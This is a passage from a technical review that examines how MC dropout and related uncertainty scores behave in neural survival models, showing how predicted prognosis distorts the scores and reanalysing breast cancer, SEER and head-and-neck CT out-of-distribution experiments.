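Mutual information measures how much we would expect to learn about which sampled network is right by observing the patient's outcome. *Introducing an Improved Information-Theoretic Measure of Predictive Uncertainty* (2023) credits Houlsby and colleagues with introducing it as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. Mutual information is zero if all passes give the same probabilities, no matter how uncertain the outcome is. Grouping the example patient's curves into four categories (year 1, years 2–3, years 4–5, and later) gives a predictive entropy of 1.226, an average entropy of 1.206 and a mutual information of 0.020.

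*Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* (Smith and Gal, 2018) showed that the variance of the sampled probabilities is, up to a constant factor, the leading term in a series expansion of mutual information. For a yes/no outcome such as survival to five years, a closer approximation is u² / [2S̄(1 − S̄)]. For the example patient, it gives 0.0188, compared with the exact value of 0.0190. The denominator is small when survival is close to 100%, so mutual information gives small differences between samples more weight there than the variance does.

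### How prognosis changes the score

In a Cox-type network, S = exp(−Λ), where Λ = H₀(t) · exp(g) and g is the log-risk. Increasing g slightly changes S at the rate

dS/dg = −Λ · exp(−Λ) = S ln S.

For small variations between passes, it follows that

SD(S) ≈ |S ln S| · SD(g).

The approximation is close for the example patient. At five years it gives 0.098, compared with an actual value of 0.097.

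The factor |S ln S| depends only on predicted survival, S. It is zero at S = 1, peaks at about 0.37 when S is about 37%, and returns to zero as S approaches 0. Two patients whose log-risks are equally uncertain can therefore get different scores. If both log-risks have a standard deviation of 0.3, a patient with a predicted five-year survival of 95% scores 0.015, while one with a predicted survival of 50% scores 0.104, seven times as high.

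For a logistic output, S = 1/(1 + exp(z)), the corresponding factor is S(1 − S). Loya and colleagues write each interval of MTLR in this logistic form. In the full MTLR formula, survival at one time depends on several scores, but the factor is still S(1 − S) if z is the log-odds of having had the event by that time. The table uses a standard deviation of 0.3 for both g and z.

| Predicted survival | Score, Cox-type | Score, logistic |
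|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| 95% | 0.015 | 0.014 |
| 80% | 0.054 | 0.048 |
| 50% | 0.104 | 0.075 |
| 20% | 0.097 | 0.048 |
| 5% | 0.045 | 0.014 |

Groups with different prognoses will therefore get different scores even without any shift. Suppose every patient in two groups has a log-risk spread of 0.3, with predicted survival of 50% in one group and 95% in the other. The detection AUROC is 1 if the 50% group is the unfamiliar one and 0 if the 95% group is, but neither result reflects familiarity. Even if the unfamiliar patients at 95% had twice the log-risk spread, they would score 0.029, compared with 0.104 for the familiar patients at 50%.

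The same effect worsens the problem in the earlier example of the 70-year-old and the 35-year-old. Their log-risks were 1.6 and −0.5, with standard deviations of 0.58 and 0.25, respectively. With a cumulative baseline hazard of 0.2 at five years, their predicted survival is 37% and 89%, and their scores are about 0.21 and 0.027. Converting log-risk to survival probability widens the gap in favor of the familiar patient from about twofold to eightfold.

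Averaging over time does not remove the effect. With a constant hazard and a log-risk spread of 0.3, the average score over five years is 0.007 for the patient who ends at 95% and 0.066 for the one who ends at 50%, about nine times as high. If a patient's curve passes through 37% during follow-up, the maximum score is about 0.37 times the log-risk spread, whatever the exact prognosis. If the curve stays above 37%, the maximum comes at the last time point and still depends on prognosis. This applies to most patients in a cohort where most survive.

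Prognosis may also help explain an odd result in Liu and colleagues' misprediction test, which focused on patients with an observed event. For DeepSurv, the dropout score had a correlation of −0.67 with the IBS on FLCHAIN, a mortality study of older adults in which 70% of the records were censored. A patient who dies despite a high predicted survival has a large error but a small score, because the factor |S ln S| is small when S is close to 1. Among patients who died, this would produce a negative correlation even if every log-risk had the same spread. Prognosis cannot be the whole explanation, because the correlation was much weaker, at −0.29, on breast cancer records with slightly heavier censoring.

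Scoring uncertainty by the standard deviation of median survival time can rank patients in the opposite order from scoring it by the standard deviation of survival probability at a fixed horizon. In a Cox-type model with a constant hazard, the standard deviation of the median is roughly the median multiplied by SD(g), the standard deviation of the log-risk. With an SD(g) of 0.3, the median's standard deviation is 1.5 years for a patient with a median of 5 years and 9 years for a patient with a median of 30 years. But the standard deviation of five-year survival probability is 0.104 for the first patient and only 0.031 for the second.

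Mutual information depends less on prognosis, but the dependence remains. In a Cox-type model with a fine time grid, mutual information is approximately half the variance of the log-risk times the probability of an event during follow-up. The patient with 50% survival then has ten times the mutual information of the patient with 95% survival, compared with about 50 times the variance u². Some dependence remains because observing a patient who will probably have no event during follow-up provides little information about the true log-risk.

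Confident predictions also limit how high the score can go. Smith and Gal note that mutual information cannot exceed predictive entropy, so a low-entropy prediction has low mutual information. Similarly, the standard deviation cannot exceed √(S̄(1 − S̄)). If the sampled curves average 99% survival, that limit is about 0.10. The example patient reached about the same standard deviation with quite modest variation in log-risk.

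### Partial remedies and what they lose

With a Cox-type model, the hospital can avoid the factor |S ln S| by scoring patients on the spread of their log-risk. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Regression Using Proper Scoring Rules*, Fishkov, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2025) moved all the sampled mean predictions of a regression model up by two units without changing their spread. None of their uncertainty measures changed, which they consider desirable. A similar shift in the example, lowering all five log-risks by two units, leaves their standard deviation at 0.283 but reduces the survival score at five years from 0.097 to 0.025.

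The log-risk scale also has drawbacks. The score no longer shows whether the uncertainty matters clinically, and it omits uncertainty about the baseline hazard. Under dropout, it can still depend on prognosis, because dropping inputs that contribute strongly to the log-risk adds variance. For example, if a linear unit has only one nonzero input and a drop rate of 20%, the standard deviation is half the absolute log-risk. A patient with an extreme prognosis then gets a high score even if the training data included many similar patients.

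For a discrete-time model, log(−log S(t)) can replace the log-risk, since in a Cox-type model it equals the log-risk plus a term that depends only on time. This measure becomes unstable near 100% survival. Two passes predicting 99.9% and 99.99% differ by 2.3 on this scale, which is more than the difference between passes predicting 90% and 40%, although hardly any treatment decision would depend on the first difference.

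A hospital can also compare each patient with familiar patients who have a similar predicted survival. A score of 0.03 might be ordinary among patients with a predicted survival of 80% but unusually high among those at 95%. This comparison works for any model, and it corrects for the factor even when the prediction is wrong, because the factor depends on the predicted survival, not the true survival.

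The comparison needs enough familiar patients at each level. Dividing 400 held-out patients into ten groups leaves 40 in each, so the top 5% of a group is two people. The comparison can also remove a real signal. If the training data contained few high-risk patients, the model's predictions may be poorly supported for all of them, and an unfamiliar high-risk patient will look normal beside the others.

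Fixing the horizon at five years makes the score independent of the time grid and gives it a clear meaning, but predicted survival at five years still varies between patients. The score also leaves out disagreement at other times. If one MTLR pass predicted 90% survival at one year and another predicted 70%, but both predicted 50% at five years, the five-year spread would be zero.

Measuring the spread at a fixed survival level instead of a fixed time, for example when a patient's mean curve reaches 90%, would give every patient roughly the same factor. But patients whose curves never fall that far during follow-up would get no score, and they may be the ones with unexpectedly good predictions.

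### Matching the measure to the task

The choice between total and epistemic uncertainty depends on how the hospital will use the ranking. *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules* (Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier, 2025) derives both from the loss used to judge a forecast. A proper scoring rule is a loss that is lowest on average when the forecast states the true probabilities. Under the model's own probabilities, total uncertainty is the expected loss of its average prediction, and aleatoric uncertainty is the expected loss that would remain if the true probabilities were known. Epistemic uncertainty is the difference between the two. Squared error gives the variance split above, up to a constant factor, and logarithmic loss gives predictive entropy and mutual information.

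Hofman and colleagues show that the best way to withhold unreliable predictions is to rank cases by expected loss, which is total uncertainty computed with the task's own loss. If a hospital judges its model by the IBS, the matching score is the average of S̄(1 − S̄) over time. The proof does not extend to the C-index, which cannot assign a loss to each patient separately. The proof also relies on the model's predicted probabilities, which may be badly wrong for an unfamiliar patient.

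Hofman and colleagues note that when there are only two possible outcomes, all their measures of total uncertainty rank cases in the same order. For survival to five years, the closer the average prediction is to 50%, the more uncertain the case. Withholding the most uncertain predictions would therefore remove many well-supported patients with predictions near 50% and keep an unfamiliar patient predicted at 98%.

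The right measure also depends on which curve the hospital reports. *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty* (2024) compared predictions from a single network, from an average of sampled networks and from one network sampled at random, and found that the best measure depended on which prediction was used. If the doctor sees the curve from a run with dropout switched off, S*, instead of the average S̄, the expected squared error at a given time is S̄(1 − S̄) + (S̄ − S*)². A score based only on the average curve omits the second term.

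Hofman and colleagues found that mutual information worked best for detecting unfamiliar cases. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and tested whether epistemic uncertainty could be used to identify images from three other collections. With dropout, mutual information reached AUROCs of 0.829 to 0.837, compared with 0.822 to 0.830 for the squared-error measure and 0.701 to 0.714 for a measure based on whether the passes chose the same class. Replacing dropout with an ensemble of five networks raised the AUROC of mutual information by 0.019 to 0.037, so the sampling method mattered more than the choice between mutual information and squared error.

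None of these tests used survival data. The detection experiments used images, and the main test of withholding predictions used a random forest on tabular records of forest cover. Survival models add a difficulty because an unfamiliar group may have predicted survival close to 100%, where mutual information and the standard deviation are both small. The argument for an epistemic measure still applies, since total uncertainty includes chance variation in outcomes, which has no bearing on familiarity. But the image results do not show that mutual information would rank unfamiliar patients correctly when their prognosis also differs.

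## The breast cancer experiments on age and stage

The claim that the spread of sampled predictions can reveal an unfamiliar age or stage group comes from one short paper that Loya and colleagues published in 2020 at a workshop on AI for affordable healthcare. Loya, Anand and colleagues (2019) had used deep ensembles on similar inputs in *A Bayesian framework to quantify survival uncertainty*. In the 2020 paper, they instead used a network with random weights and tested whether its predictions varied more for patients outside the training group.

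### Data, network and results

The records came from two public breast cancer collections, TCGA-BRCA and METABRIC. The inputs were clinical variables, including age and stage, and the expression of 47 of the 50 genes in PAM50, a panel used to classify breast tumours.

The network was a Bayesian version of MTLR with a single hidden layer. Each input fed its own hidden unit, so switching off one weight removed one input. The weights had spike-and-slab distributions, fitted by variational inference. This method differs from MC dropout, so a good result for one does not show that the other works. A later paper on prostate cancer, *Multi-task Bayesian model combining FDG-PET/CT imaging and clinical data*, used variational inference partly because earlier work had found dropout weak at out-of-distribution detection.

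To measure accuracy, Loya and colleagues trained on one collection and tested on the other. The table gives means and standard deviations.

| Measure | Cox | MTLR | Neural MTLR | Bayesian neural MTLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-index | 0.65 ± 0.10 | 0.68 ± 0.06 | 0.68 ± 0.02 | 0.71 ± 0.05 |
| IBS | 0.20 ± 0.07 | 0.21 ± 0.06 | 0.16 ± 0.04 | 0.12 ± 0.02 |

The gain in C-index over the ordinary neural network is smaller than the new model's standard deviation. The improvement in IBS is clearer. Moving from one collection to the other also changes the population, but the paper reports only accuracy for that move and no uncertainty scores.

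The uncertainty experiments used the two collections pooled together, with patients split at 60, the median age. The network trained on 80% of the older patients, or about 40% of the total. The remaining older patients, about 10% of the total, formed the familiar test group, and the younger patients, about 50%, formed the unfamiliar group. The uncertainty score was the standard deviation of predicted survival across 50 passes, averaged over time.

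The mean score was 110% higher for the younger patients than for the held-out older ones. In a second experiment, which used a network trained on low-stage patients, the mean score was 43% higher for higher-stage patients than for held-out low-stage ones.

The published paper says the network "successfully identified" the younger test group as OOD. An earlier draft with the same numbers says it identified the "pool" of young patients, which is closer to what the experiment measured, the group's average score. A doctor with one 35-year-old patient has only that patient's score and needs to know whether it is unusually high.

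In *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (2017), which Loya and colleagues cite for another part of their method, Kendall and Gal had already judged an uncertainty measure this way. They averaged epistemic uncertainty over all the pixels of a test set. The average fell as the training set grew and rose considerably on images from a different dataset. This is reasonable evidence that the measure responds to unfamiliar data, but it doesn't show how often the measure would rank a single case correctly.

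### What a ratio of averages implies for detection

Loya and colleagues give no detection AUROC, no threshold for flagging a patient and no error bars on the two differences. They also don't report how accurate the predictions were for the younger patients, so readers can't tell whether the group with the higher scores had the larger errors. The differences are percentages, so a 110% rise could be from 0.01 to 0.021 or from 0.10 to 0.21.

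A ratio of means can be converted into an AUROC only with an assumption about how the scores vary within each group. Suppose that they are lognormal, meaning that their logarithms follow a normal distribution, and that the logarithms have the same standard deviation s in both groups. If r is the ratio of the two means, then

AUROC = Φ( ln r / (s√2) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With s = 0.5, about two-thirds of a group's scores lie within a factor of 1.6 of its median. With s = 1, the factor is 2.7. The table also shows how many unfamiliar patients would be caught by a threshold that flags 5% of familiar ones.

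| s | Age (r = 2.1): AUROC | Younger patients flagged | Stage (r = 1.43): AUROC | Higher-stage patients flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.98 | 91% | 0.84 | 42% |
| 0.5 | 0.85 | 44% | 0.69 | 18% |
| 1.0 | 0.70 | 18% | 0.60 | 10% |

So the same 110% is compatible with a very good detector and with one that misses four out of five younger patients.

The lowest value of s is probably too optimistic, because prognosis alone produces more variation than that. If a group's predicted survival were divided evenly among 50%, 65%, 80%, 90% and 95%, and every patient had the same spread in log-odds, the scores at that time point would have an s of about 0.6. The AUROC would then be near 0.80 for age and 0.66 for stage. Differences between patients in the log-odds spread would usually increase s further.

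The AUROC estimates also depend on the assumption that s is the same for familiar and unfamiliar patients. The mean of a lognormal distribution is exp(m + s²/2), where m is the mean of the logarithms, so a larger s raises the mean even if the typical score stays the same. If s is 0.5 among familiar patients and 1.0 among unfamiliar ones, the age result corresponds to an AUROC of 0.63 and the stage result to 0.49, which is no better than guessing. If the two values are swapped, the age result corresponds to 0.84. Unfamiliar patients seem more likely to have the wider spread, since they range from almost typical to very strange, but confirming this would require the individual scores.

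Chance in the selection of patients is a less serious worry. The two collections together hold roughly 3,000 patients, so the smaller test group in the age experiment would have had about 300 if most records were usable. Even with s = 1, the standard error of its mean would be around 8%, far too small to explain a difference of 110%. It is harder to guess how much the difference would change if the network were retrained from another random start.

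An AUROC of 1 wouldn't be a sensible target here. The split counts a woman of 59 as unfamiliar and a woman of 61 as familiar, although their records may be nearly the same and the network's prediction for the younger woman may be sound. A more informative test would leave out patients near the boundary or plot the score against age.

### Other explanations for the higher scores

The averages probably did differ, but it is unclear whether unfamiliarity with the younger and higher-stage patients was the reason. The explanations below are inferences from the network's design and the way the score is computed. Loya and colleagues did not test them.

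**Both experiments shifted inputs that the network relied on.** Loya and colleagues ranked age, lymph node involvement and stage as the three most important inputs. Sampling the weights has its largest effect through such inputs, so both splits made the shift easier to detect. A shift in a gene that the sparse weights had mostly switched off would barely change the sampled curves, however unusual the patient's value was. Detecting the age shift also doesn't require a survival network, since recorded age already separates the two groups perfectly.

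The ranking needs some caution because the importance formula, as printed, raises the rank of inputs that the network rarely uses. The formula is |μ|/(σπ) for a weight with mean μ, standard deviation σ and probability π of being switched on. With μ = 0.5 and σ = 0.1, it gives 5 for a weight that is always on and 25 for one that is on in a fifth of the passes, but their actual ratios of mean to standard deviation are 5 and about 0.5. The ranking may still be right, since age, nodes and stage are well-known risk factors in breast cancer, but it came from a model trained on a random sample of all patients. A network trained only on the over-60s may weight age differently.

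**The effect of weight noise grows with the size of the input.** Suppose the training patients have a mean age of 70 with a standard deviation of 7 years, and the network receives each age as the number of standard deviations from that mean. A woman of 50 then has the value −2.9. In a linear unit, noise in the weight on age moves her prediction 2.9 times as much as that of a woman one standard deviation from the mean. Exact Bayesian linear regression does the same, so the effect is not a mistake. But the extra spread depends on distance from the average age, not on a lack of similar patients. A woman of 90 has the value +2.9 and gets the same extra spread, even if the training data contain many women of 90.

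The paper doesn't report how the inputs were scaled, and the direction of the effect depends on the scaling. If the network received age in years, the younger women had smaller inputs, so weight noise would have changed their predictions less, and the 110% would need another cause.

In this network, a single ReLU unit, which outputs zero for negative inputs, carries all the information about age. If its weight is positive and its output starts to rise near the average age, the unit outputs zero for every patient younger than that in every pass, and age adds nothing to the spread of their predictions. If the weight is negative, the unit is active for these patients and the spread can be large. The output layer can describe part of the same age effect with either sign, so the sign may depend on the random start of training. One trained network is therefore weak evidence of how the method behaves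 in general.

The simplest explanation for the stage result is that prognosis changes the score on its own. With a logistic output and a fixed spread in log-odds, the score is proportional to S(1 − S), where S is predicted survival. This factor is 0.09 at 90% survival and 0.1275 at 85%, which is 42% higher. A five-point drop in predicted survival would therefore produce almost the whole observed difference, even if the network were no more uncertain about the log-odds. Higher-stage patients do have worse survival, and five points would be a small difference.

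The age result is harder to attribute to the factor S(1 − S). This factor can't exceed 0.25, so for it alone to produce a ratio of 2.1 at a given time, the familiar patients must have a predicted survival of at least 86%. If the recorded event is death from any cause, women under 60 would also tend to have better predicted survival, which would lower their scores. For example, with 60% survival in the older group and 80% in the younger, an equal spread in log-odds would make the younger group's score a third lower. To be 110% higher, it would need more than three times the spread in log-odds. However, younger women more often have aggressive tumours, and predictions outside the training range can be too high or too low, so the direction of the effect is a guess without the predicted curves.

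These figures all assume that the spread in log-odds doesn't depend on prognosis. Blattmann, Lindenmeyer and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit versus explicit Bayesian priors for epistemic uncertainty estimation*, found that it does in a variational network that predicted death from prostate cancer within 13 years. The variance of the log-odds was often highest for predictions close to 0 or 1. They suggest that it grows as 1/[p(1 − p)], where p is the predicted probability, because the training loss hardly changes when an extreme prediction moves. If the breast cancer network behaved this way, the score would vary as the square root of S(1 − S). Prognosis alone could then explain the stage result only if survival fell from 90% to about 76%. It could explain the age result only if survival in the familiar group was at least 94%, which seems too high for women over 60 followed for many years.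 On either assumption, the age experiment is better evidence than the stage experiment.

TCGA-BRCA and METABRIC come from different hospitals and used different technology to measure gene expression. If one collection supplied more of the younger or higher-stage patients, part of the higher score could come from these differences rather than from age or stage. Repeating the comparison within each collection would check this.

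### Experiments that could separate the explanations

Both collections are public, so the experiments in the table need no new patients. Each experiment should report a detection AUROC as well as the means.

| Experiment | Result if the score tracks unfamiliarity | Result under another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Train on patients under 60 and test on older ones | Older patients score higher | Younger patients still score higher (prognosis or tumour type) |
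| Compare patients with the same predicted survival | The difference remains | The difference shrinks or disappears (prognosis) |
| Train on patients under 50 and over 70, and test on those in between | The middle group scores higher | The middle group scores the same or lower (input size) |
| Split on a gene with little effect on survival | The unfamiliar group scores higher | No difference (only important inputs count) |
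| Retrain from many random starts | Similar result each time | The result varies or changes sign (ReLU unit for age) |

Reversing the age split would be the most useful test, and it needs only a second training run. If older patients then had the higher scores, that would rule out an explanation based on something peculiar to younger women. It would not rule out input size, because the unfamiliar patients lie far from the training average in both directions. The gap in middle age matters because patients in it would be unfamiliar but have ages close to the training average.

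*On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* proves a limit that gives reason to expect trouble in the gap. The limit applies to ReLU networks with one hidden layer and independent Gaussian weights. If two patients differ only in age, at −1.5 and +1.5 standard deviations, the variance of the network's output for anyone between them cannot exceed the sum of the variances at the two ends. If each end has a variance of 0.01, the variance in the gap is at most 0.02, however the network is trained. In a test on two separate clusters of points, variational inference gave no more uncertainty between the clusters than next to them. A much slower sampling method that comes close to the exact posterior gave markedly more uncertainty in the gap, so the failure came from the approximation and not from the network.

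The proof covers Gaussian weights, so applying it to the spike-and-slab network is an inference. The same restriction holds for the variance from the output weights, because those weights are drawn independently here, but the variance from the first layer would need a separate proof. The proof also concerns the network's raw output, and converting that output to a survival probability changes the score again.

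### Later work on age and stage splits

No later study appears to have repeated either experiment with this kind of network, although Loya and colleagues called for tests in larger cohorts from several institutions. The closest successor is *Using Bayesian Neural Networks to Select Features and Compute Credible Intervals* (2023), which also uses sparse random weights to predict individual survival curves. Its abstract reports good feature selection and trustworthy credible intervals on two synthetic and three clinical datasets but doesn't mention held-out ages or stages.

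Researchers have mostly repeated the expectation without testing it. Lillelund and colleagues describe the Bayesian MTLR network as a way to capture uncertainty for individual patients, and write that a Bayesian model's confidence intervals diverge where there is no data. Their comparisons used test patients similar to the training patients. *DPsurv* (2025), which presents a model that predicts survival from microscope slides, again used TCGA patients with breast cancer, along with patients with four other cancers. It compared the model's intervals with those of MC dropout and deep ensembles by how often they contained the observed survival times, which tests calibration rather than detection of unfamiliar patients.

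*Unlabelled Data Improves Bayesian Uncertainty Calibration under Covariate Shift* (2020), one of a few related studies, used an MC dropout network to predict prostate cancer mortality. The network was trained on patients from the United States and applied to new patients from Britain. Its inputs included age and clinical stage, but the shift was between countries, so several patient characteristics and treatment practices could differ at once.

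MacRae, van der Hoek and colleagues (2026), in *An evaluation of uncertainty quantification methods and measures*, retrained their models on growing numbers of patients instead of holding out an unfamiliar group. The four outcomes they predicted included whether patients with throat cancer would survive two years. If the spread measured missing knowledge, it should have fallen as the training data grew. For MC dropout it did not fall on any of the outcomes, and for deep ensembles it fell only on dryness of the mouth. Because they used dropout and not spike-and-slab weights, these findings don't directly contradict the breast cancer result, but they do weaken the general assumption behind it that more spread means fewer similar patients.

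As late as 2026, Zhao and colleagues wrote that they knew of no benchmark for OOD detection in cancer survival prediction before their own, which was scanner-based. The later test closest to the age and stage experiments is by Liu and colleagues, who scored dropout patient by patient on cancer records from SEER, a US registry.

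## Patient-by-patient detection tests on survival models

The breast cancer experiments compared only group averages. Two later studies used a detection AUROC to measure how well the score ranks individual patients. Liu and colleagues trained survival models on breast cancer records and tested them on patients with heart disease. Zhao and colleagues trained models on CT scans of head and neck cancer and tested them on scans made with other scanner settings. In both studies, MC dropout performed close to chance for some models and worse than chance for others.

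### Breast cancer models tested on heart disease patients

Liu and colleagues used SEER records of 323,772 breast cancer patients, with 18 characteristics per patient. They trained on 60% of the patients and tested on 20%. Their five models were DeepSurv, DeepHit, Deep Survival Machines (DSM), a random survival forest, and BNNSurv, the Bayesian Cox-type network from the 2023 comparison of dropout and variational inference. DSM builds each survival curve as a weighted mix of standard curves. A random survival forest averages the predictions of many decision trees.

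For MC dropout, Liu and colleagues used 100 passes and the maximum-over-time score described earlier. The dropout rate was 10% for DeepSurv and DeepHit, and the paper lists no rate for DSM. They scored ensembles of ten models the same way. The table gives the AUROC for telling heart disease patients from held-out breast cancer patients, and includes two versions of SurvUnc, their proposed method.

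| Score | DeepSurv | DeepHit | DSM | Random forest | BNNSurv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MC dropout | 0.358 | 0.524 | 0.445 | – | – |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.493 | 0.499 | 0.558 | 0.516 | – |
| Bayesian sampling | – | – | – | – | 0.483 |
| SurvUnc (forest) | 0.621 | 0.631 | 0.638 | 0.625 | 0.627 |
| SurvUnc (network) | 0.638 | 0.657 | 0.667 | 0.643 | 0.636 |

With DeepSurv, dropout gave the heart disease patient the lower score in about 64% of pairs. If the scores in both groups were normally distributed with the same spread, a threshold that flagged 5% of the breast cancer patients would flag about 1.5% of the heart disease patients. Ensembles did not show this reversal, but three of their four results were within 0.02 of chance.

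The AUROC of 0.358 is probably not due to chance in which patients were tested. When two groups of n patients have the same distribution of scores, the standard error of the AUROC is about 1/√(6n). About 17,000 of the held-out breast cancer patients died during follow-up, and if the test used all of them, the standard error would be around 0.003. But the paper only resamples the test patients and gives no results for dropout on several separately trained copies of DeepSurv, so retraining the model from another random start might give a noticeably different AUROC.

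The make-up of the heart disease group also affects how to interpret these numbers. The paper describes these people only as diagnosed with heart disease, but SEER is a cancer registry, so they are probably cancer patients who died of it. If so, the deaths that distinguish them from the other group happened years after the hospital made the record, and at diagnosis many of them would have looked like any other older woman with breast cancer.

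The training data also included many patients as old as the heart disease patients, whose mean age was 74.8 years (standard deviation 10.4), compared with 60.5 (15.1) for the breast cancer patients. If the ages are roughly normal, about one breast cancer patient in six was older than 74.8, which is several thousand training patients even if the figures describe only those who died. In the 2020 age experiment, by contrast, the training data contained nobody from the unfamiliar age group. A good measure of missing knowledge could therefore reasonably give an AUROC near 0.5 on the SEER test, but there is no obvious reason for it to give 0.358.

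### What age alone would achieve

A useful yardstick for these AUROCs is a detector that ignores the survival model and ranks patients by age. If age is normally distributed in both groups, its AUROC is

Φ( (74.84 − 60.52) / √(15.13² + 10.40²) ) = Φ(0.78) ≈ 0.78.

This is higher than every figure in the table, including those for SurvUnc.

The comparison overstates how well age detects unfamiliar patients, because it assumes somebody knew beforehand that they would be older. A hospital without that knowledge could score each patient by how far their age is from the breast cancer patients' average, in either direction. If ages are again assumed to be normally distributed, the AUROC falls to about 0.60, because many of the breast cancer patients are much younger than average and the distance score flags them too.

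So a subtraction using one of the 18 characteristics does better than dropout and ensembles did with any of the models, and almost as well as SurvUnc. These figures are approximate because real ages are not exactly normally distributed, but the gap between 0.60 and 0.358 is too large for that to matter much.

### How SurvUnc learns from misordered pairs

SurvUnc compares patients with one another instead of using repeated passes. Liu and colleagues randomly choose about 50 training patients who died and call them anchors. For each training patient who died, they take the anchors who died later and compute the share that the survival model placed in the wrong order relative to that patient.

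Suppose a patient died after one year, and the model had predicted a one-year survival of 95%. Four anchors died later, with predicted one-year survival of 97%, 90%, 80% and 70%. All four should have had a higher prediction than the patient, but only one did, so the share of misordered pairs is 0.75. If the model had predicted 60% for the patient, all four pairs would have been in the right order and the share would be 0.

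A second model, either a random forest or a small neural network, then learns to predict this share from the patient's characteristics, and its prediction is the uncertainty score. This works with any survival model, because the second model needs nothing from it except its predictions. Training the second model takes less than five minutes on the SEER data, and the results level off at about ten anchors.

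This procedure doesn't measure how far a patient is from the training data. Liu and colleagues attribute SurvUnc's detection results to information the anchors carry about the training population, but the results may instead come from the training labels. For a given time of death, a patient with better predicted survival has more anchors ranked below them, and so a larger share of wrongly ordered pairs. The second model should therefore learn to give high scores to patients with good predicted survival. Patients with high scores did generally live longer in the synthetic dataset, although Liu and colleagues attribute this to errors that build up in long-term predictions.

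If the heart disease patients had better predicted survival than the breast cancer patients, their SurvUnc scores would tend to be higher for that reason alone. Their dropout scores would tend to be lower, because in a Cox-type network the factor |S ln S| shrinks as predicted survival approaches 100%. This one difference could then produce both the 0.64 for SurvUnc and the 0.36 for dropout on DeepSurv.

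It is unclear whether the groups differed in this way. Women who die of heart disease after breast cancer may have had milder tumours, and the heart disease group lived longer before death, an average of 55 months compared with 42. But they were also older, which would shift the predictions in the opposite direction. Comparing heart disease and breast cancer patients with the same predicted survival would settle the question, but the study does not do this.

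### Errors and withheld predictions

Liu and colleagues also tested whether patients with higher scores had larger prediction errors, by correlating the scores with the IBS and by withholding the most uncertain patients. The table shows the results for dropout, with SurvUnc's C-index in the last column for comparison.

| Dataset and model | Correlation with error | C-index, 10% withheld | C-index, 50% withheld | SurvUnc (network), 50% withheld |
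|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLCHAIN, DeepSurv | −0.67 | 0.782 | 0.685 | 0.935 |
| FLCHAIN, DeepHit | −0.04 | 0.784 | 0.733 | 0.940 |
| FLCHAIN, DSM | −0.58 | 0.780 | 0.687 | 0.940 |
| SUPPORT, DeepSurv | −0.30 | 0.600 | 0.563 | 0.762 |
| SUPPORT, DeepHit | 0.43 | 0.648 | 0.656 | 0.692 |
| SUPPORT, DSM | −0.12 | 0.613 | 0.613 | 0.731 |
| SEER, DeepSurv | −0.29 | 0.857 | 0.832 | 0.961 |
| SEER, DeepHit | 0.44 | 0.908 | 0.953 | 0.961 |
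| SEER, DSM | −0.64 | 0.866 | 0.832 | 0.959 |

Including the synthetic data, the correlation for dropout was negative in 10 of 12 combinations. On FLCHAIN, DeepSurv's C-index was 0.798 with no patients withheld, and removing the half that dropout rated most uncertain made the ranking much worse. Errors in survival time also got worse. With DeepSurv on SEER, the average gap between the predicted median and the actual time of death grew from 41 months with 10% withheld to 47 months with 50% withheld. With SurvUnc, the gap shrank from 36 months to 22.

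DeepHit was the exception on SUPPORT and SEER. Liu and colleagues suggest that its training loss, which rewards correct ranking, makes the spread of its predictions more informative. On SEER, the dropout score had a correlation of 0.44 with DeepHit's errors, compared with 0.33 and 0.32 for the two versions of SurvUnc. Using dropout to withhold half the patients also left a lower IBS, 0.240 compared with about 0.27. Although it tracked errors better, the same score identified heart disease patients barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.524.

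Liu and colleagues seriously weakened these error tests by withholding only uncensored patients, those whose death was on record, and analysing errors only among them. They reasoned that patients in real use have not yet been censored. But a hospital cannot know in advance which patients will die, and selecting them afterwards can reverse the result.

Suppose a model's five-year predictions are perfectly calibrated, so that five of 100 patients with a predicted survival of 95% die, as do fifty of 100 with a predicted survival of 50%. Across all patients, the mean squared error at five years is 0.0475 at the 95% level and 0.25 at the 50% level. A score that is higher near 50%, as the standard deviation of survival tends to be, is therefore higher where the errors are larger. Among only the patients who died, the errors are 0.9025 and 0.25, so the same score is higher where the errors are smaller.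 The score can therefore correlate negatively with error among patients who died and still be useful among all patients.

The same choice helps SurvUnc. A score that rises with predicted survival will flag people who died despite a good prediction, who are the model's worst mistakes in this test. The same score would mostly flag patients who go on to do well if it were applied to all clinic patients. Some of the rise in C-index to 0.93 and above must come from this selection of patients, but it is hard to say how much without a test on all patients.

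MacRae and colleagues got the opposite result for dropout when they included the survivors. In their head and neck cancer models, withholding the most uncertain half of the patients raised accuracy for all four outcomes, including survival to two years. For difficulty in swallowing, accuracy rose from 0.8 to over 0.9. They counted a prediction as correct if it fell on the right side of 50%, so removing predictions close to 50% would raise accuracy even if the score did not measure familiarity. The survival result also rests on a test group of 85 patients, about a quarter of whom would have died. But the result shows that the falling C-index in the SEER experiments is not a general property of dropout scores.

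The detection AUROCs do not depend on the rule for withholding patients, but they come from researchers who were testing their own method against dropout and had no particular reason to look for a better version of dropout. To their credit, Liu and colleagues tried three ways of reducing the sampled curves to one score and kept the one that worked best, but they report no comparison of drop rates. In a linear unit, the drop rate multiplies every patient's variance by the same number, so changing it could change the ranking only if the fitted weights also changed.

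### Scanner shifts in head and neck cancer

Zhao and colleagues built their benchmark, CURE-OOD, from RADCURE, a public collection of CT scans that a hospital took between 2005 and 2017 to plan radiotherapy. They kept 2,366 patients and predicted four outcomes: death (792 events), local recurrence (300), regional recurrence (134) and distant spread (293). For each of four scanner settings, they trained on patients scanned with the more common values and counted those scanned with the less common values as OOD. They trained one model for each pairing of outcome and setting, 16 in all, and tested each on 100 familiar and 100 OOD patients.

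Some differences between the groups were small. Familiar scans had a slice thickness of 2 mm, and OOD scans had 2.5 mm. The smallest pixel spacing in the familiar group was 0.976 mm, and the largest in the OOD group was 0.969 mm. Zhao and colleagues also resampled all scans to a common resolution before training, which removes part of the difference in spacing and thickness. Exposure time differed most clearly, at 1,000 milliseconds in the familiar group and between 1,831 and 2,289 milliseconds in the OOD group.

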